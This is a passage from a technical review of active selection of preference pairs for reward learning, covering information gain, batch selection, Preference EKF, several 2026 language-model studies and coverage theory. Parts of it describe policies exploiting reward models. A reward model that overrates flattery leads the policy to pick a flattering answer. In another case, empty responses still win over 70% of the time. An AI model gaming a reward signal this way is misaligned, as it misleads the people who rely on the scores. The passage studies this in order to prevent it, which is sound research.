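| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40%, 60% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10%, 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
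| 60%, 99% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Volume removal extends the halving algorithm to noisy labels. Every candidate reward has a weight, and after each answer the learner multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate assigned to the answer. The learner picks the pair expected to remove the most total weight. If the candidates' weighted average probability for one of the two answers is p, the expected share removed is 2p(1 − p).

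This score depends only on the average prediction, so it is the same for the first three rows. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that volume removal gives its highest score to a question that shows the labeller the same trajectory twice. Every candidate then predicts 50% and loses half its weight, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. They also give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal selects a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same to the labeller. In practice the method has worked reasonably well because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck before it finds a useless one.

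For pairs, volume removal ranks candidates in the same order as another common rule, the entropy of the average prediction, so selecting by entropy has the same flaw.

Information gain avoids it by subtracting the labeller's own uncertainty. The learner draws a set of plausible reward functions, computes each one's prediction for every candidate pair, and picks the pair with the highest information gain under the formula above. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used this rule with Gaussian processes, an older kind of model, and reported large improvements over random sampling.

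Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal for linear rewards. With simulated users, they learned the weights faster using information gain in all four environments. They also asked 15 people about a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 people about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the rewards learned from those questions.

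Ensemble disagreement is a substitute that takes less computation, and it can be measured in two ways. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses the score v(1 − v), where v is the share of members that prefer A. This score doesn't reflect how confident the members are, so predictions of 40% and 60% score the same as 10% and 90%. It is also zero for the pair in the last row, where the members agree on the winner but disagree greatly about the size of the gap. With three members the score can only be 0 or 0.22, which leaves many ties. The second measure, the variance of the predicted probabilities, can take more values and is usually closer to information gain, although it gives less weight to disagreements about lopsided pairs.

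Both versions and information gain fail when all the ensemble members share a mistake, because the ensemble then doesn't show that a label might be very useful. Information gain also relies on the assumed model of label noise, so, like Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, it overvalues near-ties if labellers answer them carelessly.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which Bıyık co-wrote, states that there is no known guarantee that picking the most informative question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık and colleagues had earlier argued that it provably does, but their argument doesn't allow for the way an answer can make a later question more valuable.

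### Questions that matter for behaviour

Selecting pairs by information gain treats every unknown about the reward as equally worth resolving. Suppose a learner knows neither whether a labeller likes short answers nor whether they like rhyme, and the policy will never write verse. One pair would reveal the taste for rhyme with 99% reliability, and another the taste for short answers with 90% reliability. The first is worth 0.92 bits and the second 0.53, so the learner would choose the pair about rhyme.

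Ellis and colleagues let the developer say what matters, by choosing a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave. The rule then works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of plausible reward functions, given the labels so far.
2. Compute the similarity of every two functions in the sample.
3. For each candidate question and each possible answer, average these similarities, giving more weight to functions that made the answer likely.
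4. Average over the possible answers, and ask the question with the highest result.

In the example, let the similarity be 1 if two reward functions agree about short answers and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn functions agree 50% of the time. The rhyme question doesn't change this, but the question about short answers raises it to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so the rule picks the question about short answers.

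The similarity measure can be how well two rewards predict each other's preferences on target pairs, or how closely their rankings of a set of trajectories agree. Information gain is the special case in which the measure is the log-probability of the reward parameters. The idea resembles the design by Han, Goyal and Ma, which averages uncertainty over the responses the trained policy would generate.

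Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on three problems where the labelled pairs and the target pairs came from different sources. The first used synthetic features, the second switched from one feeding robot to another, and the third switched from veterinary questions on Reddit to philosophy questions. In all three, using simulated labels, their rule learned rewards that fitted the target better than information gain did. However, only their rule had access to examples from the target. A closer comparison would use a version of information gain that measures uncertainty about the target pairs instead of the parameters. The method also needs samples from a well-behaved posterior distribution, and Ellis and colleagues leave extending it to deep networks for future work.

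### Choosing a batch

Retraining a network after every label is slow, and several people may be labelling at once, so developers usually choose pairs in batches. Taking the pairs with the highest individual scores works poorly because two pairs with almost the same feature difference get almost the same score, so if one is chosen, the other usually is too.

When two pairs are nearly identical, the second adds much less information than its score suggests. If the two ensemble members predict 10% and 90% on both pairs, each answer alone provides 0.53 bits, but the two together provide only 0.74, even if the answers vary independently. No number of copies can provide more than 1 bit, because the answers only help distinguish between two members. A pair about a separate question could have added its full value.

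Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, first keep the 200 pairs with the highest information gain and then look for a varied set of ten among them. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pairs from 200, so finding the best batch exactly is impractical and they use approximate methods. One of these, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and drops the less informative one.

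Their main method uses a determinantal point process, which scores a whole batch by the determinant of a matrix. The entry for pairs i and j is q_i × s_ij × q_j, where q is a pair's information gain and s_ij is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the feature differences move apart. For a batch of two, the determinant is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s₁₂²).

Two pairs worth 0.5 bits each with a similarity of 0.99 have a score of 0.0012. If the second pair is worth 0.4 bits but the similarity is 0.5, the score is 0.03, which is 24 times as high. The algorithm builds the batch by repeatedly adding the pair that gives the largest determinant.

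The comparison used five simulated control tasks, with 100 random linear rewards per task and labels without noise. The determinant method learned fastest on four tasks and successive elimination on the fifth. Taking the top ten questions was the worst method overall. Batch selection took about three seconds per question, while choosing questions one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds on the four tasks where it was feasible. Part of this difference comes from the search space rather than batching, because the one-at-a-time method searched over all possible trajectories while the batch methods picked from a prepared list.

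Swapping the two members of a pair reverses the sign of its feature difference, so the similarity measure treats the same comparison in the opposite order as a very different one. A developer can fix this by also including one pair's similarity to the reversed version of the other.

### Mixed results in games and simulated robots

The best-known early test of ensemble disagreement gave mixed results. Christiano and colleagues replaced their disagreement rule with random selection and kept the rest of the method the same. For each task, they used as many simulated labels as they had collected from people. They concluded that the rule was a "crude approximation" to the value of a question and that it made performance worse in some tasks.

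The timing of the labels mattered more. If all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model had no data on the behaviour that the agent learned later. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Random pairs drawn from the agent's current behaviour avoid this problem without any estimate of uncertainty.

Later results are also mixed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that selecting comparisons by disagreement helped on some robot-arm tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. In *LEMUR* (2026), selecting the most uncertain comparisons from a pool ten times as large as the number needed gave only a modest gain over random selection, and clip length mattered much more. That test measured uncertainty by entropy, which combines label noise with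 uncertainty about the reward, so we can't infer from it how well information gain would have done.

The size of the pool may explain some of the differences. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 pairs from a maze task, and the learner used 15 labels. When the learner chose from one person's 100 pairs, random selection did slightly better than selection by disagreement. With all 600 pairs available, disagreement did slightly better, and with the original dataset, at least ten times larger, it did consistently better. A small pool contains few exceptional pairs, so a selection rule can't improve much on random selection. However, the differences on the human labels were small, and six people are too few to confirm this explanation.

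### Preference EKF

Training an ensemble multiplies the computation by the number of members. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose Preference EKF, a method that needs less computation. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Preference EKF treats the network's weights as the quantity to estimate and each label as a measurement.

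A filter has to store how the errors in all the weights are related. The main experiments used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 5,377 weights, and the matrix of their covariances has about 29 million entries. Preference EKF only lets the weights vary along 200 directions, which cuts the matrix to 40,000 entries. It works like this:

1. Train the network on eight labelled pairs and save its weights at 200 points during training.
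2. Find the main directions in which the weights moved. Every later version of the network is the final trained one plus some combination z of these directions.
3. Start with a normal distribution over z.
4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full network, and use them to find the pair with the highest information gain.
5. Get the label, update the distribution and return to step 4.

The update compares the label y, which is 1 or 0, with the predicted probability p. In simplified form, it adds K × (y − p) to the mean of z, where

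K = S h / (hᵀ S h + v).

S is the current covariance matrix of z, h measures how much p changes along each direction, and v is the assumed label noise. A label therefore moves the estimate most along directions that are both uncertain and relevant to the pair, and reduces the uncertainty along them. The filter uses each label only once.

The filter simplifies by setting v to 0.07 for every pair. A Bradley–Terry label on an exact tie has a variance of 0.25, so the filter gives labels on near-ties too much weight. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to the noise settings, so a developer would have to tune them.

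They tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots and mazes. Each learner chose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000, in addition to the eight warm-up labels, and a simulated labeller answered wrongly 5% to 15% of the time. The alternatives were:

- an ensemble of five networks;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions;
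- a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights;
- last-layer sampling, which draws many versions of the final layer only.

The score in the table is the average quality of predictions on new pairs over the whole run, on a normalised scale.

| Method | Gain from active over random selection | p-value of the gain | Lead of active Preference EKF over the active version |
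|---|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

Preference EKF had the highest score, although its lead over last-layer sampling was not statistically significant. Active selection added only about 0.01 to its score, and with random selection it still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active selection. When both used random selection, Preference EKF scored about 0.16 higher than the ensemble. On these tasks, the method of fitting the reward model to a few dozen labels mattered far more than the choice of pairs to label.

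The ensemble's gain of 0.12 shows that active selection can help a lot when the learner is weaker. A study that reports only such gains can therefore make a selection rule look more valuable than it would be with a better learner.

The rule for choosing pairs also mattered. With disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, neither Preference EKF nor last-layer sampling did better than with random pairs. Disagreement did especially badly on a robot-hand task and a large-maze task.

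Preference EKF's clearest advantage is speed. An active run took 12 minutes, while the ensemble took about five times as long, the Laplace approximation took 355 minutes and last-layer sampling took 780. The other methods were slower mainly because they retrained on all the labels after each question. When Zhou and Biyik cut this retraining to match the amount of computation Preference EKF used, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn.

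On crowd-sourced human labels for the same kind of task, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and none did better with active than with random selection. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the labellers had different preferences, which a single normal distribution cannot represent. In the simulated tests, better predictions did not lead to better behaviour, as policies trained on the five methods' rewards performed about equally well.

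Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether Preference EKF would work for reward models the size of large language models. For tasks with camera images, they first trained an image network on 150 labelled pairs, then froze it and applied the filter only to the small network on top. On these tasks, Preference EKF did about as well as an ensemble. A 2026 language-model study by Google DeepMind instead used an epistemic network, an added component trained to represent uncertainty.

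## Label savings measured on language models

Tests on language models have produced conflicting estimates of how many labels active selection saves. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the saving ranged from large to none, depending on the selection rule and on whether the labels trained a reward model or a policy.

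This work builds on methods from 2024 and 2025. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) chose pairs with an epistemic network and needed far fewer labels, but it updated only the reward model, not the language model. According to Asghari and colleagues, other methods from this period cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

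### Google DeepMind's online experiment

Asghari and colleagues started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on example answers but not on preferences. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, plus 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

The labels were simulated using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. This reward model scored both responses, and the label was drawn at random from the resulting Bradley–Terry probability. Success was measured by the win rate, which is the same reward model's average probability that a labeller would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

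The team compared four procedures, each using one label per prompt and batches of 64 prompts:

- Offline: the starting model writes every response. Once all the labels are in, the developer fits a reward model and trains the policy against it.
- Periodic: after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the developer retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far. The new policy then writes the next responses.
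- Online with random pairs: the reward model and the policy both change after every batch. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and two of them, drawn at random, go to the labeller.
- Online with chosen pairs: the current policy again writes 16 responses, but an ensemble decides which two go to the labeller.

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks, or heads, on top of the reward model's last layer. Each head predicts the preference probability for all 120 possible pairs, and the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across heads goes to the labeller. Each head includes a fixed random network, which helps keep the heads different from one another. The ensemble affects training only through the choice of pairs, because the policy learns from a separate, single reward estimate and training the heads does not change the rest of the reward model.

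### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs

The tenfold saving compares online training on chosen pairs with offline training, so it includes the effects of every other difference between the two procedures. For example, the online learner gets labels on the current policy's responses instead of the starting model's. It also makes more use of the reward model. The offline procedure trains the policy on two randomly drawn responses per prompt. The online procedure also uses responses that score near the top and bottom of the 16, and for every labelled pair it trains the policy on three pairs that nobody labelled.

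Online training also needed a fix that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The policy update makes a response more or less likely in proportion to a signal, p − 1/2, where p is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one. If p is 0.7 for one response, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With these signals, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. Adding a small positive constant to both signals prevented the fall. For example, a constant of 0.05 changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so the update strengthens the better response more than it weakens the worse one. Reverting to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate gave worse results than the nudge.

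Both online procedures include the nudge, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of pair selection. Both did much better than offline training, and the version with chosen pairs did best. That version had a larger network for its single reward estimate, but this probably matters little, since the same change did not help the other procedures. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* (2026), a newsletter review, concludes from the curves that periodic training and online training with random pairs "help but do not close the gap". Asghari and colleagues give a label saving only for the full method, so we can't say how much of the tenfold figure is due to selection.

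Some of the benefit may come from avoiding near-duplicates. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." These variances were measured before the ensemble was trained on any labels, when its disagreement mostly reflects how differently the language model represents the two responses. A developer could get that part of the benefit without an ensemble by picking the two least similar responses. It would be useful to test the ensemble against that simpler rule.

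### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels with offline training. They did not measure this 1,000-fold gain. They fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each procedure, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and then extended both curves. The offline data stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve 5,000-fold.

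The projected gain at a million labels is very sensitive to the exponents. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply that the exponent b is about 2.2 times as large for the online curve as for the offline one. If the offline exponent were 20% higher and the curve still passed through the same point at 200,000 labels, the projected gain would be about 240-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which cannot be confirmed from the offline data.

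### Random pairs in online DPO

Oh and colleagues tested selection in online DPO, which trains the policy on labelled pairs of its own responses. They used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples each. The labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. In each setting, the judge that labelled the pairs also measured the win rate against the starting policy.

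The selection rule follows a 2024 method called active preference learning and has two steps:

1. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the policy gives its own responses the lowest average log-probability.
2. Among the responses to these prompts, label the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely the policy makes a response than the starting policy did.

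This is very different from choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement. High entropy may only mean that a prompt has many good answers. A large implicit gap means the policy already strongly favours one response. If every member of an ensemble gave that response a 95% chance of winning, the disagreement would be zero, but this rule would still rank the pair highly.

The table gives win rates in per cent for the settings with GPT-5 judges, averaged over three runs.

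| Task | Judge | Policy | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 49.1 |

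Random pairs did better than selected pairs in all six rows. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on the starting policy, so training on the selected pairs barely improved the model on the instruction task. With reward models as judges, the results were mixed. On the instruction task, for example, random pairs won with all three policies when DeBERTa was the judge and lost with all three when Skywork was.

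Selection also made training much slower. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit of selecting pairs. They measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training to check whether the policy had lost general abilities. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, it changed by less than half a point. The spread between runs suggests that one in three of the random-pair runs had collapsed with each judge. But selection did not reliably prevent collapses. On the instruction task with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

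These collapses also show that a win rate can mislead. In one Gemma-2B run, the responses shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, but the empty responses still had a win rate above 70% under the Beaver reward model.

### Nine selection rules on the same responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares nine methods of choosing a pair. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote one response to each of about 60,000 prompts, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response in a pair counted as preferred. Five of the methods use an ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model to estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate.

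Each rule produced a dataset with one pair per prompt. The team used each dataset to train two models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model: a policy, trained with DPO, and a reward model. The policy gain in the table is the average improvement over the starting model on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model picks the better response. Both gains are in percentage points.

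| Rule | Pair | Mean scores (preferred, rejected) | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.5, 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the others | 4.7, 3.8 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 4.9, 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | 4.5, 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
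| InfoMax | Most uncertain preference probability | 3.7, 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two responses that are probably among the best | 4.9, 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 4.9, 4.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | Probably one of the best and one of the worst | 4.8, 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap that the uncertainty allows | 4.7, 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

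The paper treats differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. For policies, the rules that choose pairs with large quality gaps clearly did best. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, so choosing pairs saved only about a third of the labels.

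InfoMax, the closest of the nine to Google DeepMind's rule, produced worse policies than random selection but a reward model that was about as good. The same happened on two other prompt collections. On a fourth, its reward model was 5 points worse than random selection's.

DeltaQwen had the highest policy gain, although it uses no labels. It always treats the 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. The policy gains therefore can't come mainly from information about people's preferences in the labels. DPO also trains the policy to imitate one text in each pair and avoid the other, and a large contrast between the two appears to make this training more effective. DeltaQwen's reward model was much worse than the random one, probably because its pairs always came from the same two models.

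The policy gain also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, the gain from random pairs rose to 12.3 and 16.6 points respectively, while the gain from DRTS was 15.8 and 18.1. The lead of DRTS over random pairs fell from 8.1 points with DPO to 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO.

The reward-model gains of DRTS and DeltaUCB are less certain than the table suggests. In five repeat runs with different random seeds, they averaged 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the random rule's single result. One likely reason is that the team tried up to 12 settings for each ensemble-based rule and kept the one with the best benchmark score, whereas the random rule had no settings to tune. Picking the best of 12 noisy results raises a score by about 1.6 standard deviations even if all the settings are equally good. The policy gains held up much better, at 11.4 and 10.1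 points in the repeat runs.

### Why the results differ

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main baseline | Offline training | Online DPO with random pairs | Random pairs and fixed rules |
| Candidate responses | 16 from the current policy | Several from the current policy | One from each of 30 models |
| Selection rule | Ensemble disagreement | High entropy, then large implicit gap | Nine rules |
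| Source of labels | One reward model, with random noise | Three reward models and GPT-5 | Scores from Qwen3-235B |
| Measure of success | Win rate | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | Benchmarks for policies and reward models |

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared selection with random pairs in online training, which already benefits from fresh responses. The equivalent comparison in the DeepMind experiment is between its two online procedures. Selection helped there too, but the paper doesn't express the gain as a number of labels saved.

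A more important difference is probably how the labels are used to train the policy. In the DeepMind experiment, the labels trained a reward model, which then scored many other responses. A labelled pair could therefore be useful even if neither response was worth imitating. The policy still trained on pairs with large reward gaps, but the reward model supplied those pairs without extra labels. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled responses, and InfoMax tended to pick responses from small, erratic models. This would explain why choosing uncertain pairs worked for DeepMind but produced poor policies in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Zhao and Jun also found gains from selection when the labels trained a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, which gave only some improvement over offline training.

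Choosing pairs with large gaps helped DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback* but not in the tests by Oh and colleagues, probably because the gap estimates came from different sources. *ActiveUltraFeedback* took them from an ensemble built on a strong reward model, while Oh and colleagues took them from the policy itself. At the start of DPO, the policy has not changed yet, so every implicit gap is zero and the rule gives no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, it picks the pairs where the policy already favours one response most strongly. If the policy's implicit gap is 2 and the label agrees with it, the size of the loss gradient is 0.12, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no implicit gap. The rule therefore tends to use labels on preferences the policy has already learned.

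The candidate pools also differed. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* restricted its pool to the 15 largest models, the policy gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. Responses from a single policy may vary too little in quality for a rule based on large gaps to work well. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's candidates also came from a single policy, although DeepMind selected pairs by disagreement instead of large gaps.

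Using DPO does not rule out a benefit from selection. Han, Goyal and Ma obtained better DPO policies by choosing pairs in advance, although their larger test still used at least half of the 160,800 available pairs. The negative result from Oh and colleagues is therefore good evidence against their rule but weak evidence against active selection in general. They acknowledge testing only one rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. A direct test would run DeepMind's ensemble rule and random selection on the same models and prompts, once with a reward model and once with DPO.

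None of the three studies collected new human labels, so the savings they report may not hold with human labellers. In the robot and maze tests by Zhou and Biyik, active selection helped several methods with simulated labels but none with crowdsourced labels.

### Computing cost per label saved

Active selection reduces labelling but requires more computing, because the developer has to generate and score responses that nobody will label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives enough detail to estimate how much computing is needed for each label saved. Generating 30 responses to each of the 60,000 prompts took about 600 GPU-hours, scoring them with the judge took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32.

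Suppose DPO performs as well with 10,000 chosen pairs as with 60,000 random ones. Generating 30 responses for each of 10,000 prompts takes about 100 GPU-hours, and selection adds about 5. Generating two responses for each of 60,000 prompts takes about 40 GPU-hours. The developer therefore uses an extra 65 GPU-hours to save 50,000 labels, or about 5 GPU-seconds per label saved.

Selection is well worth the computing when humans label the pairs. The annotators timed by CH-Wang and colleagues took about seven minutes per comparison of long answers, so 50,000 labels at that speed would take about 5,800 hours. The Qwen3 judge needs only about 2.4 GPU-seconds per pair, so with AI labels, selection would use about twice as much computing as it saves on labelling, though training on fewer pairs would offset some of the difference.

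Selection saves a smaller share of labels for reward models, because 40,000 chosen pairs replace only 60,000 others. Saving those 20,000 labels takes about 380 extra GPU-hours, or 70 GPU-seconds per label. That is still small compared with seven minutes of a person's time, but only if the saving is real, and the repeat runs give some reason to doubt that.

The twentyfold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured seems less serious when people provide the labels. Selection added 172 seconds of GPU time per cycle, less than half the time CH-Wang's annotators needed for a single comparison. The bigger problem is that the rule did not consistently reduce the number of labels needed.

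Asghari and colleagues report the number of parameters the DeepMind method adds (well under 5% of the model) but no running times. The number of generated responses gives a rough idea of the computation needed. For each label, the online method generates 16 responses to the labelled prompt and 16 to another prompt used only for training the policy, which makes 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Offline training on 200,000 labels needs 400,000 responses for labelling and about 400,000 more for training the policy. By this count, the tenfold saving in labels required no extra text generation.

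## From reward error to the quality of the trained policy

A reward model can be accurate on almost all of its labelled pairs and still lead to a bad policy. Training the policy is in effect a search for high-scoring responses, so it tends to find those that the reward model scores too highly, however rare they were among the labelled pairs.

### How one rare mistake spoils a policy

Developers usually train the policy to maximise the average learned reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The best policy for this objective is

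π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r̂(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r̂ is the learned reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting policy writes one particular bad response once in 100,000 attempts. The true reward of that response is −2, and every other response has a reward of 0. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the bad one 1.5.

Averaged over the starting policy's responses, the squared error is only 0.00012. But training multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^15, or about 3.3 million, so the trained policy produces the bad response 97% of the time and the average true reward falls from 0 to −1.94. If the developer labels 10,000 random pairs from the starting policy, the chance that at least one contains the bad response is only 18%.

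Coverage measures this risk. In its simplest form it is

C = the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses y,

where μ(y) is the share of labelled responses that are y. The mean squared reward error on the policy's responses is at most C times the error on the labelled ones. In the example C is 97,000, which turns an error of 0.00012 into one of about 12.

### Why the best-scoring response can be the wrong one

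This ratio is too strict for text, since long responses hardly ever repeat. With a linear reward, labels on other responses with similar features also help. Zhu and colleagues therefore define coverage through the features. Their coefficient is

√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where u = the average over prompts of φ(best response) − v.

Σ is again the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, and v is a fixed reference vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. Subtracting v doesn't change how responses rank. A small coefficient means the labelled pairs vary in the direction that separates the best responses from the reference.

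They also construct a case with four responses in which the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward leads to a bad choice. For illustration, the features could be flattery, which lowers the true reward by 1, and a worked example, which raises it by 0.1. Of 10,000 labels, 9,999 compare A with B and one compares B with C.

| Response | Flattery | Example | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward minus two standard errors |
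|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 | 1.4 | −3.1 |
| C | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The single label for B and C favours B with probability 27%, and the table shows the result when it does. Maximum likelihood then makes the weight on flattery as large as the assumed limit allows. The mean squared gap error on the labelled pairs is still below 0.001, because 9,999 of them give no information about flattery. A policy that picks the highest learned reward chooses A and loses 1.0 compared with D. Over both outcomes of the single label, the expected loss is about 0.27, and more labels on A and B would not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of labels above one.

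A appears in almost every labelled pair, so counting how often people labelled each response would not have revealed the problem. Finding it requires checking whether anyone compared A with the alternatives that the policy could choose instead.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic policy maximises a lower confidence limit on the reward instead of the estimate. The last column of the table gives a rough version of this limit, with every reward measured relative to C. The weight on flattery is estimated from one label and has a standard error of about 2.3, so A and B drop far below C. The weight on examples has a standard error of 0.02, which leaves D slightly ahead. With only 1,000 labels, D would fall just below C, so the pessimistic policy would choose C and lose 0.1.

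For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most twice the product of the coverage coefficient and their bound on the estimation error. In the example, the coefficient of D is almost exactly 1, so the loss shrinks as 1/√n. The coefficient of A is about 100, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because only the best response has to be well covered. If the best response isn't well covered, the same guarantee holds relative to any other policy that the data do cover. Zhu and colleagues also show that, given enough labels and more than six features, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

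The simulation of the four responses used between 10 and 500 labels, with 100 runs for each number of labels. As the number of labels increased, the data-weighted parameter error fell steadily, but the ordinary policy did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

A developer who trains a whole neural network has no exact confidence set. Zhu and colleagues point to approximate methods, and they see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a form of pessimism. That penalty is a weak substitute when the starting policy writes responses that nobody compared, because it depends on how often the starting policy writes a response, not on how well people's labels determine the response's reward. If the starting policy wrote all four responses equally often, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would still choose A about 800,000 times as often as D.

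### Labelling the current policy's responses

Instead of distrusting unfamiliar responses, we can have people label them. If the policy starts to favour flattery, pairs drawn from it will contain more flattery, and a few labels comparing flattering and plain answers will correct the reward. Online training collects labels this way, and Asghari and colleagues found that it beat offline training even when the pairs were chosen at random.

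*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage for a simple form of online DPO. In each round, the learner draws n pairs from the current policy, gets labels and fits a new policy to that batch alone. The target is the policy that maximises the true reward minus the usual penalty.

They measure coverage by variance. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of π's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of the target π* by a policy π is the smallest C for which

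wᵀV(π*)w ≤ C × wᵀV(π)w for every direction w.

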